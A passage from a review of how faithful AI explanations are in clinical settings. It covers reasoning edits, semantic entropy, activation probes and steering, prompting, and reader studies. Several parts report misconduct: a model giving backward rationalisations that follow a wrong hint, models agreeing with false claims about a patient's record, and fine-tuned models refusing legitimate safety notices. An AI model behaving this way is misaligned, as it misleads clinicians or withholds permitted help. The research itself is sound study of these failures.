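Cutting the chain short changed answers 8 to 18 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant note to it. The written reasoning therefore influenced some answers, even though accuracy stayed about the same. This agrees with what Zaman and Srivastava found when they pasted reasoning into clean prompts. Deleting a sentence from the question changed answers 14 to 17 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant one, except in Meditron, where there was no difference. Meditron changed its answer 72% of the time when a sentence was deleted, which without the irrelevant-sentence control would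 suggest that it relied unusually heavily on the evidence.

The edits to the chain were also mild. None deliberately introduced a false clinical claim, and the question was still there, so a model that lost a step could work it out again. A stronger test on the chest-pain case would insert "the D-dimer is normal" into the chain and let the model continue. A model that relied on its written reasoning should then become less sure of embolism. Its confidence should not fall if it ignored the written reasoning, or if it checked the claim against the record and found no such result. The experimenter would have to read the continuation to tell those two cases apart.

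Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that they don't drive the answer. They deliberately avoid "unfaithful", which would mean that the chains also misdescribe what did drive it. Suppose a model settles on embolism as soon as it reads about the flight and the heart rate, then writes a chain that cites both. The chain is accurate, but editing it won't change the answer. If the triage sentence had determined the answer instead, the same chain would be both decorative and unfaithful. Editing the chain can't distinguish these cases, but changing the triage sentence and the record one at a time can.

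The results apply mainly to small models. The 11 open models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their accuracy ranged from 24% to 68%. The 72.9% rate doesn't cover the other three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers had saved only their answer letters. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, had a lower rate of 50.9%. That isn't much of an improvement, because the rate was lower mostly as a result of its answers changing more often without any mention of the edit.

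### Changing the words and the image

When the record includes a scan, experimenters can alter the image as well as the text. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to the wording or the image in questions about chest X-rays, whereas earlier experiments removed whole images. They scored six models' explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation credits what actually influenced the answer) and whether their expressed confidence was appropriate.

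Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models scored 1.4%, although some open-source models were just as accurate. Their clinical fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. One explanation can therefore be about as medically sound as another but much less faithful to where the answer came from. Models that acknowledged a planted cue didn't necessarily base their explanations on the image, much as Claude could mention a wrong hint and still follow it.

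Four radiologists checked the automated scoring. Their rankings agreed with it fairly well on attribution, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The correlation was 0.39 for fidelity and only 0.09 for confidence, so the confidence scores deserve little weight. Moll and colleagues report them with caution.

Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image did. The size of that difference depends on how strong each cue was, and it is hard to compare the strength of a sentence with that of a mark on an X-ray. The crossed design avoids some of this difficulty because the experimenter can choose an image that ought to settle the question. For the chest-pain patient, the two images could be a CT scan with a visible clot and one with clear arteries and a patch of pneumonia, each paired with both triage sentences. If the diagnosis still followed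 the triage sentence, even an accurate, detailed description of the scan would be a rationalisation.

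## What repeated sampling and internal measurements reveal

Variation between identical runs, which the removal experiments subtracted as noise, can also be a warning. If a model gives a different diagnosis each time it reads the same chest-pain record, the record probably doesn't settle the question for that model, however confident each answer sounds.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. Their software puts the same question to a model several times and changes only the random seed. It then groups the answers by meaning, so that "PE" and "a blood clot in the lung" count as one answer. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, which a language model judges. The score is

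semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*),

where *p* is each group's share of the answers and the sum runs over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Two equal groups give 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but simple counts worked about as well.

The original test of semantic entropy, published in 2024, used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and math word problems. The researchers drew ten answers to each question. For a randomly chosen pair of right and wrong answers, semantic entropy ranked the wrong one as less certain 79% of the time on average. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which also rises when only the wording varies, and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. Asking the model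 worked better with larger models, so semantic entropy's advantage over that method may be smaller with current models.

Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Their results therefore concern how models recall facts from training. A clinical prompt, however, includes the patient's record, which a model can misread or embellish even when it has the relevant knowledge.

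For longer text, the software splits a passage into claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer them from scratch. Applied to the chest-pain explanation, this might catch an invented D-dimer level, since a model that generated 850 the first time could easily generate 1,400 the next. An invented result of "raised", with no number, is harder to catch because the natural question, "What did the D-dimer show?", presupposes a result, so every new answer may be "raised" again.

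### How a cue can remove the warning

The figures in this table are invented. Pleurisy is inflammation of the lining of the lung.

| Prompt | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 4 embolism, 3 pneumonia, 3 pleurisy | 1.09 |
| Record, triage team suspects embolism | 10 embolism | 0 |
| Record, triage team suspects pneumonia | 10 pneumonia | 0 |

Without a triage sentence, the entropy is close to 1.10, the maximum for three groups, so a doctor would know to be careful. Adding either triage sentence lowers the entropy and removes that warning, even though nobody has examined the patient again.

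The formula is working as intended, because it measures how much the answer varies given the whole prompt, including the triage sentence. A CT scan showing a clot would be a much better reason for the model to give the same answer every time, but it would also bring the entropy to zero.

The triage team's suspicion would seldom justify giving the same diagnosis in every answer. With the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier, it should raise the probability of embolism from 40% to 67%. If the model answered embolism 67% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other diagnoses, the entropy would fall only to about 0.87. The answers may not match that probability, because a model that always names its most likely diagnosis will give the same answer ten times even when it is not at all certain.

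Changing the seed reruns the choice of tokens with the same cue in place each time, so the cue has to vary too. One way to do this is to pool the answers from the two cued prompts. With equal numbers of samples from each,

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within each prompt + the part due to the cue.

The pooled answers are ten embolisms and ten pneumonias, with an entropy of 0.69. The entropy within each prompt is zero, so all of the variation is due to the cue. If each prompt had produced five of each diagnosis, the pooled entropy would still be 0.69, but none of it would be due to the cue. Statisticians call the part of the entropy due to the cue mutual information. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a similar extension that uses rephrased or counterfactual prompts as a form of cross-examination.

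Ten samples are also too few to show that a model always gives the same answer. A model that answers "embolism" 74% of the time in the long run still has about a 5% chance of giving that answer ten times in a row, which would produce a score of zero.

The grouping step can cause the opposite error. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others only the year, so the software treated them as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. "Pulmonary embolism" and "pulmonary embolism in the right lung" could be split the same way, because the longer phrase entails the shorter one but not the reverse. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) objects that fixed groups depend on the order of the answers and on noisy judgements of meaning. Its method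 lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and the paper reports steadier uncertainty estimates on general question answering.

This doesn't help with priming, because if all ten answers are identical, Li and Du's score is also zero, and so is any other measure of how much the answers to one prompt differ.

### Reading properties from a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. With an open model, researchers can record them and train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the input or output from the activations alone. A probe might learn to tell chest-pain records that contain a D-dimer result from records that don't. If it succeeded while the model still wrote "a raised D-dimer" about records with no D-dimer result, the model's activations would have contained the information needed to avoid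 the error.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a gap of this kind in triage. They gave 400 short cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's written replies flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

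That subtraction mixes two measures. The probe's 98.2% is the chance that it ranks a random hazard above a random harmless case, while 45% is the share of hazards that the model flagged. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 16% of harmless cases, as the model did. The probe would probably still flag far more of the hazards.

The choice of cases is a bigger concern. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, but 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the doctor's style would score about 83%. The actual score was 98.2%, so style can't explain the whole result. If that score describes a single ranking of all 400 cases, the probe must have ranked the hazard above the harmless case in at least 92% of pairs where the doctor wrote both. For pairs of real messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same arithmetic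 guarantees only about 70%. The evidence that the model encodes hazards is therefore good for doctor-written cases and weak for the messages a clinic would receive.

### Probing for mirages

*Mirage Probes* applies the method to runs in which the model did receive an image. The output alone can't identify mirages in such runs, so the researchers labelled responses indirectly, by running each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in largely the same words, they labelled the response with the image mirage-like. If the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image non-mirage-like. They left out unclear cases.

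A probe could do well on such labels just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had another model reword each question four times. They kept the questions for which one wording produced a mirage-like response and another didn't, so each pair of responses shared an image and nearly the same text. This left 164 responses from Ovis2.5-2B and 738 from Qwen3-VL-32B, both open models. The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of probe and of a simple classifier that used only the words of the response, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

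| Model and method | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, words only | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Ovis, probe on the run with the image | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Ovis, probe on the difference between runs | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen, words only | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| Qwen, probe on the run with the image | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Qwen, probe on the difference between runs | 96% | 79% | 76% |

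The probes on the run with the image picked up information beyond the wording, but not enough to identify mirages reliably in individual patients. The researchers state that these probes beat the words-only classifier for every model, benchmark and part of the network. In their appendix, however, the probe scored 63% and the classifier 67% for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where they had only 18 paired responses.

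Probes on the difference in activity between runs with and without the image appear to perform much better, and the researchers recommend them as mirage detectors. But the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image, so a probe could score highly by detecting that the model had declined to answer without the image, which a reader could also see from that response.

The label can be wrong when the image and the patient's history support the same diagnosis. If the chest-pain patient's CT scan shows a clot, a model that examined it carefully would diagnose embolism, and a model without the scan might make the same diagnosis from the flight. The similar responses would then count as a mirage even though the model given the scan had used it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that the study has no wrong-image condition. Giving the model another patient's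 scan, one without a clot, would help, because a model that still described a clot almost certainly did not see it in the image.

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages come from two mechanisms. One is textual bias, in which the model answers from the question's wording and ignores visual information. The other is a spurious image, in which the model's internal state resembles one produced by a real picture and the model answers from that state. The researchers suspect that spurious images occur on VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. For Ovis, the text of the VQA-RAD questions lowered the probability of the correct answer on average, whereas the text raised it on the other two benchmarks.

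*Mirage* left open whether a model's invented description influences its answer. A spurious image could influence the answer, but the evidence for spurious images is indirect. VQA-RAD questions differ from the others in length, format and subject, and any of these differences could make a probe's task easier. The researchers call the two mechanisms a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the activations.

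### Changing the activations

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but it doesn't show that the model used it. To test that, researchers change the activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations as the model writes. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a test of what is necessary and sufficient for an output, and linear probing as a test of whether a straight boundary can separate two kinds of activation.

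Probing a model's components and removing them can give very different results. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, studied models that gave in to false claims about a patient's record. In their example, the record gives a blood level of 4.2 mmol/L, the user insists on 6.2, and the model agrees and recommends a drug that the patient doesn't need. They used probes to rank the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how well each one separated grounded replies from unsupported ones. They then tested the top 48 and kept only those whose removal reduced the unsupported claims. Their example for MedGemma, a medical model with four billion parameters, lists four such heads. If that is the full set, removing most of the heads that carried the information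 did not measurably reduce unsupported claims.

Basu and colleagues had similar trouble using a good probe to improve triage. They calculated the average difference in activations between hazards Qwen had caught and those it had missed, then pushed the model's activations in that direction. A mild push corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and undid 5 of the 65 correct detections, while a random push of the same strength corrected 7. The strongest push corrected 19 and undid 4. Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers apparently calculated the push from the same cases they tested it on. The counts also exclude any new false alarms among harmless cases.

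The researchers conclude that current methods can't reliably turn what a model encodes into correct output. They may have intervened in the wrong place, so the failures don't prove that Qwen ignored the hazard information. In another of their experiments, intervening on either the chosen features or random ones changed no hazard classifications, which suggests that the intervention barely reached the output.

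Interventions have worked better on simpler attributes. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and nearly all were women. When the researchers copied in the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and amplified it, the model described men instead, and little else changed meaningfully.

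They then applied the method to hospital notes about patients with anxiety, removing words that revealed gender and setting gender only through the model's activations. They asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. In one sample output under the female setting, the model said the patient might be at risk and cited anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and an eviction. The output printed beside it, for the male setting, reported no direct indication of risk. If both describe the same notes, as the layout suggests, the female output is a clear case of rationalisation. The cited findings may well all be in the record, but the gender setting determined whether the model treated them as signs of risk.

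The amplification limits what this experiment shows about ordinary use, because copying the activation at its natural strength did not change the gender of the invented patients. Amplifying the signal can show that gender is able to change an answer, but not how often it does when a doctor types "58-year-old woman".

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Hint experiments show that a suggestion changed the answer but not how it did so, and researchers therefore still disagree about explanations that leave the hint out. Tracing activity inside the model could help, because it might show whether the model used the steps in its explanation to reach the answer or produced them to fit an answer it already had.

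Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, contains the best-known demonstration. Its attribution graphs map which internal features contributed to later ones and, through them, to the output. In some cases, the researchers found the model working backwards from a goal to produce earlier parts of its response. In one example that Anthropic summarises, researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem and an incorrect hint. Claude produced a plausible argument that agreed with the user without following the logical steps, and the researchers could see this happening in the trace.

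A hypothetical clinical counterpart could use the Wells score, a points system for suspected embolism in which more than 4 points makes embolism "likely". A heart rate above 100 adds 1.5 points, so the chest-pain patient, whose heart rate is 104, gets 1.5. Judging embolism more likely than any alternative adds 3. Suppose the prompt says, "I make the Wells score 4.5." A model working backwards from that figure needs another 3 points, so it writes that pneumonia is less likely than embolism. A model that had compared the two diseases could write the same sentence, but tracing might show whether the figure of 4.5 had influenced the sentence.

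This evidence shows that backward reasoning can happen, but not how common it is. The hint demonstration uses a single mathematics problem, and Anthropic calls it a proof of concept. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight in only about a quarter of the cases they tried. Backward reasoning is also easier to recognise in a mathematics problem, because the intermediate values must add up. A clinical explanation such as "Mildly reduced oxygen, which fits an embolism" has no such value to trace.

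In larger experiments, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared editing a model's written reasoning with patching its internal activations. Models solved problems in several linked steps, and one step was changed in a way that should produce a particular new answer. Testing for that answer is stricter than counting any change. Editing the text suggested that 88.2% of cases were faithful. Patching gave a figure 11.4 points lower for the same cases, and the gap reached 20 points on the easiest ones. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the patching figure fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

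Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. It probably does in some cases, because a model that rereads an altered sentence may follow it even if it hadn't relied on the original. Basu (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, raises the same problem for medical images, where a model that follows edited reasoning may be following any text that looks authoritative. But patching can also miss real influence. If the model stores a fact in several places, changing one copy may not change the answer, just as deleting the flight from a case may not when a swollen calf also points to embolism. The true figure could lie between the estimates from text editing and patching.

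### Internal studies of clinical explanations

In their 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical work that performed causal mediation on internal representations or compared a model's internal reasoning with its stated reasoning. One person screened the sources and the team kept no complete search log, so they may have missed studies. Researchers had changed activations in medical tasks by then: Ahsan and colleagues for gender and race, Basu and colleagues for triage, and Tripathi and colleagues for false claims about records. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) did so for different kinds of error in reports on medical images.

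These four studies aimed to change or correct outputs. Causal mediation would instead measure how much of a cue's effect passes through a particular part of the model, as Zaman and Srivastava did with written reasoning. On the chest-pain record, a researcher could compare "the triage team suspects embolism" with "the triage team suspects pneumonia". Suppose the model gives embolism a probability of 80% with the first sentence and 20% with the second. The researcher reruns the embolism prompt but replaces the activations at the last token before the reasoning begins with those from the pneumonia prompt. If the probability falls to 30%, the activations at that token accounted for 50 of the 60 percentage points of difference. Most of the triage sentence's effect would then have been in place before the model wrote any reasons, and an explanation that credited only the flight would be hard to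 defend. If the probability stayed near 80%, the sentence might be acting later, by influencing the reasoning as the model wrote it.

A hospital that uses a commercial model through the developer's interface usually can't run this experiment, because the interface returns text and perhaps some token probabilities, but not activations. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with open models. The models probed or patched in these medical studies had between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Developers could make the same measurements on their own larger models. The hospital can still sample each case ten times, change the triage sentence and sample again, because counting the answers requires only the text.

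## What reduces unsupported explanations in use

Rerunning a case with a different triage sentence can expose an unreliable explanation. To make such explanations less common, a hospital can change the prompt, choose a model with different training, add software checks, or change how doctors use the output. An explanation can include details that the record doesn't support, give reasons for an answer that a cue determined, or express more confidence than the evidence justifies. A measure that helps with one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

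### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. The cautionary line that Omar and colleagues tested reduced elaboration on false details, and a longer prompt can make the model check what evidence it has before it answers. In the chest-pain case, the model would have to list the D-dimer, ECG and imaging as missing before it named a diagnosis. It could still write "a raised D-dimer" afterwards, but that would contradict its list.

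Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt of this kind on four models. The standard prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The evidence-sufficiency prompt required four headed parts: the evidence present, the evidence missing, a judgement on whether the evidence was sufficient, and the answer. It also told the model to avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. Each model answered the same 300 items under both prompts, which gave 1,200 pairs, so differences in item difficulty can't explain the result. Afrasyab had removed test results or other clinical details from many of the items.

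A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether each response was unsafely overconfident, which roughly means that it gave a definitive diagnosis or plan on insufficient evidence. It flagged 49.3% of responses to the standard prompt and 24.7% of responses to the other prompt. In 348 pairs it flagged only the response to the standard prompt, and in 52 only the response to the other prompt. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on complete cases with a known diagnosis.

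| Model | Flagged as overconfident, standard → sufficiency prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −58 points |

The prompt is worth using with GPT-5.5 but not with Gemini, which went from diagnosing 75% of the complete cases correctly to 17%, mostly because it stopped giving diagnoses. Over all 330 complete cases, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. That 30-point drop is larger than the 19-point average of the four losses in the table, so Gemini must have supplied well over a quarter of the cases. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the diagnoses, and no clinician checked its grading.

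Afrasyab also tested whether the judge was simply favoring responses with headings. On the same items, the judge flagged 46.7% of responses to the standard prompt, 37.7% with the same four headings but no instruction to hold back, and 22.9% with the full sufficiency prompt. The headings alone therefore lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, and adding the instruction to hold back lowered it by another 14.8. When the headings came with an instruction to commit to a definitive answer, the rate rose to 79.8%. A hospital template that requires "one final diagnosis" could presumably have a similar effect.

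### How much of the gain depends on the judge

The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 1,200 pairs, the reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Of the responses both models scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 and Sonnet alone flagged 15. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of responses that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and sided with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could judge. Afrasyab excluded a third clinician, whose rationales were nearly identical on 79 of 90 items. In another sample, most clinicians considered 6.7% of responses unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%.

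GPT-5.4-nano seems to have flagged definite answers as overconfident even when they were justified. It flagged 64.0% of the standard responses to full-information cases, above its overall rate. The definition of overconfidence, which the paper words in two ways, may partly explain this. In the introduction, a response is overconfident if it neither states its uncertainty nor asks for missing information, but in the methods, either omission seems to be enough. Under the looser wording, a judge could flag a properly hedged response just because it didn't request another test. The sufficiency prompt raised the share of responses that asked for missing information from 10.6% to 63.8%, so if the judge applied the looser wording, the prompt would have removed many such flags without making the responses much safer.

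The improvement is probably real, though smaller than 24.7 points by clinicians' standards. The rate of potentially harmful treatment recommendations, as counted by the judge, also fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. The study's only author founded the company that funded it, but that company has no ties to the models' developers.

This prompt mainly addresses unwarranted confidence, though it may also make a model less likely to invent results it has just listed as missing. The study didn't add suggested diagnoses to its cases, so it doesn't show whether the prompt would weaken the effect of the triage sentence. A model could list the missing D-dimer, judge the evidence insufficient, and still name embolism as the leading possibility only because the triage team suggested it.

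### Permission to refuse a false premise

Some requests contain a mistake that the model has the information to detect. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so a letter urging people to switch from one to the other because of side effects makes no sense. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 such requests, each about a different drug. They had already found that these models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly.

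GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading letter all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B wrote it 47 times. Llama 3 70B refused 21 times (42%), so it complied 58% of the time. Mass General Brigham's press release about the study, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, gives 42% as the lowest rate of compliance, but that is Llama 3 70B's rate of refusal.

Telling the models that they could refuse made GPT-4 refuse 32 of 50 requests and GPT-4o refuse 31. When the prompt also reminded them to recall how the brand and generic names were related, both refused 47 and gave the correct reason each time. With both instructions, Llama 3 70B refused 46 requests and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse, but usually without explaining what was wrong, so a user would learn little from its refusals.

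The models already had the relevant knowledge, as GPT-5 apparently did when a warning stopped it from elaborating on invented tests. Permission to refuse is easy to add to any prompt. The reminder is harder to generalise because it points to the specific fact that exposes the mistake, and Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can write one for every possible false premise. For patient records, a broader version might work, such as "check that the record contains every result the question mentions". It would apply to "How does the D-dimer change your assessment?" even if the doctor hadn't noticed the problem. The drug study doesn't test this, and checking a record is a different task from recalling that two names refer to one drug.

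### Training models to refuse

Developers can also fine-tune a model to behave as desired by training it further on a small set of examples. Chen and colleagues collected 300 good refusals that GPT models had written with both additions in the prompt. They then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B to give those refusals in response to the requests without the additions.

After the training, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, up from 12 before, and gave the correct reason for 79. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason for 70. The training also carried over to requests that treated a singer or writer and their pseudonym as two people, or two names for one place as two places, so the models had learned something more general than a list of drug names.

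However, the fine-tuned models also refused some valid requests. The researchers wrote 20 such requests, based on real drug recalls, real government announcements and plausible event cancellations. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 of them and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance because the models explained each refusal by saying that the request might be unrealistic. The Mass General Brigham release states that the training didn't lead to over-rejection and cites steady scores on ten benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and a model could pass a medical exam and still refuse to write a letter about a genuine recall. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of legitimate safety notices would be a serious defect in a hospital.

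The refusals are also hard to avoid by training alone. A model can infer from its training data that Tylenol is acetaminophen, but that data can't show whether a regulator recalled a drug last week. The model needs a document or a search tool to tell a false premise from recent news. The models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* had a similar problem with valid images.

Developers can adapt a general model to medical text or images, but Kim and colleagues found in *Medical Hallucination* that this specialisation didn't by itself make models safer. In experiments consistent with that finding, MedGemma-4B usually gave a diagnosis for photographs with the skin lesion hidden, and Med-Flamingo accepted most false statements once a model-written rationale accompanied them. Medical text teaches a model what a D-dimer usually shows in embolism, but not whether anyone has measured this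 patient's. Training on it might even make an invented result sound more convincing. Many specialised models are also small, so comparing them with the largest general models mixes the effects of specialisation and size. A cleaner test would compare a medical model with the general model it came from.

### Comparing answers before showing one

Software around the model can catch some failures without changing the model. The first check for a missing scan doesn't need AI, because the program can confirm that the upload succeeded before it sends the question. It is harder to tell whether the model used an image that did arrive.

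O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026) built MARCUS, a system for interpreting heart tests. According to its code page (AshleyLab, *MARCUS*), it has one model each for ECGs, ultrasound scans and MRI scans of the heart. A coordinating program splits up each question, sends the parts to the right models and combines their replies.

Asadi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MARCUS, describe the safeguard. Before the coordinator accepts a specialised model's reply, it asks the model reworded and counterfactual versions of the question and obtains a reply without the image. If the image makes no difference to the reply, the coordinator treats the reply as a likely mirage. The specialised models still produced mirages about as often as the large general models did, but the rate for the whole system fell to zero, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

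How much a rate of zero shows depends on the number of trials. If a system produced no mirages in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In their abstract, O'Sullivan and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the design "confers resistance" to mirages. They also report that MARCUS scored 70% on cases that combined several kinds of heart test, compared with 22–28% for leading general models. That gap reflects specialised training on heart data as well as the comparison with image-free answers, so it doesn't show how much the comparison helps.

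Every question needs several runs, which makes the answer slower and more expensive. The comparison can also reject good answers, because a scan and the patient's history may support the same diagnosis. To avoid this, the software would have to compare the detailed findings, such as the location of a clot, as well as the diagnosis.

A difference between the two answers doesn't prove that the model read the image correctly, either. *ECG Mirage* (2026) studies predictions from health records and ECG images, and adds a third condition in which the model receives the ECG of another patient with a different outcome. In an invented example, a model makes errors for 30% of patients from the record alone and for 25% when it also gets their ECGs. If the error rate is also 25% with other patients' ECGs, the improvement can't have come from anything specific to the patient. The paper calls this pattern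 ECG confusion. It uses the term ECG neglect for cases where the model does no better with the correct ECG than with the wrong one or with none.

That test needs a group of patients with known outcomes, so it suits a hospital that is choosing a model. But if the wrong ECG misleads the model badly, the correct one will look useful by comparison even if it adds nothing to the record.

The same software could detect answers that depend on a cue. Before showing a diagnosis for the chest-pain patient, it would run the case with and without "the triage team suspects pulmonary embolism". If both runs gave embolism, the doctor could treat the model's opinion as at least partly separate from the triage team's. If the run without that sentence gave pneumonia, the software could display both answers with a notice that the triage note changed the diagnosis. This check would work even if the model's explanation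 left out the cue, which the hint experiments suggest often happens. However, the software would have to recognise which sentences are cues, and a long record may contain a dozen colleagues' opinions that overlap with the findings. None of the systems described here runs this check routinely.

Requiring exact quotations, by contrast, targets unsupported details and would leave the influence of the triage sentence untouched.

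### What readers can judge

The remaining safeguard is the person reading the answer. To see what readers notice, Afolabi and colleagues had three models each answer 30 health questions from the forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Average rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
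| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Lay people trusted the models about equally, with average ratings only 0.15 apart. But their ratings of whether the advice gave clear steps differed by 0.71, more than the physicians' ratings of accuracy did. The researchers' conclusion that physicians could tell the models apart while lay people found them all about equally good therefore fits the lay ratings for trust, but not for clear steps. Lay people noticed differences between the answers, but those differences hardly affected which model they trusted.

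Physicians also gave the three models almost the same score for logical consistency, even though they thought GPT-5 was clearly more accurate, so an answer can apparently be well argued but medically weaker. For GPT-5 and Gemini, lay people tended to trust the answers that physicians rated as more logical (correlations of 0.50 and 0.45). Their trust correlated with physicians' accuracy ratings only for Gemini (0.47, against 0.03 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Claude). Some of these correlations could be due to chance, because there were dozens of them and only 30 answers per model. The raters in each group also agreed only moderately.

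The lay group had an average age of about 25 and included many students, so older patients might respond differently. Both groups' ratings measure how plausible the answers were, not how faithful.

### When an explanation changes a reader's mind

Ratings don't show what people do with an answer. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. They chose an option, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer.

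Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With the average model, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of all trials. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right on 93.4% of its questions, and 6.6% for a small Llama-based model that was right on half. Participants who began with the correct answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right, so part of the 10.3% probably reflects second thoughts or confusion that had little to do with the model's mistake.

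The experiment had no group that reconsidered the questions without an analysis, so the benefits are also hard to interpret. When the model was wrong, participants changed 32 answers to the correct one and, judging from the published percentages, only about 15 away from it. The analyses may have contained useful facts despite their wrong conclusions. Participants may also have done better just by looking at the question again.

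One participant's explanation shows how an unsupported suggestion can outweigh a finding stated in the question. The patient had earwax but reported hearing well, so the participant chose the right answer. The model's analysis then raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, though the question described none, and the participant switched answers.

Cheng and colleagues attribute harmful changes like this to the models' wording, and they link 58.9% of the written reasons they coded to authority bias, meaning deference to the AI as an expert source. That deference may have been reasonable, since the models were right in 65% of trials, noticeably more often than the participants were at the start. The experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the advice, because it didn't give people the same wrong answer in persuasive and plain versions. The researchers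 did vary the wording while holding the information fixed, but with language models making the decisions instead of people.

A randomised trial could use the chest-pain case to test whether a wrong suggestion does more harm when the model explains it. The patient would have pneumonia. One group of doctors would see only the model's suggestion of embolism, another would also see a fluent explanation citing the flight and the heart rate, and a third would get no advice. If the second group made more mistakes than the first, the explanation itself would be harmful, even though every finding in it was real.

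Participants in this experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. Doctors who read the explanation first have no earlier judgement to compare it with, so it may influence them more. A hospital could ask doctors to record a provisional diagnosis before opening the model's answer. This would take time with every patient, and some doctors would resent it, but it would preserve an opinion formed without the model's explanation.
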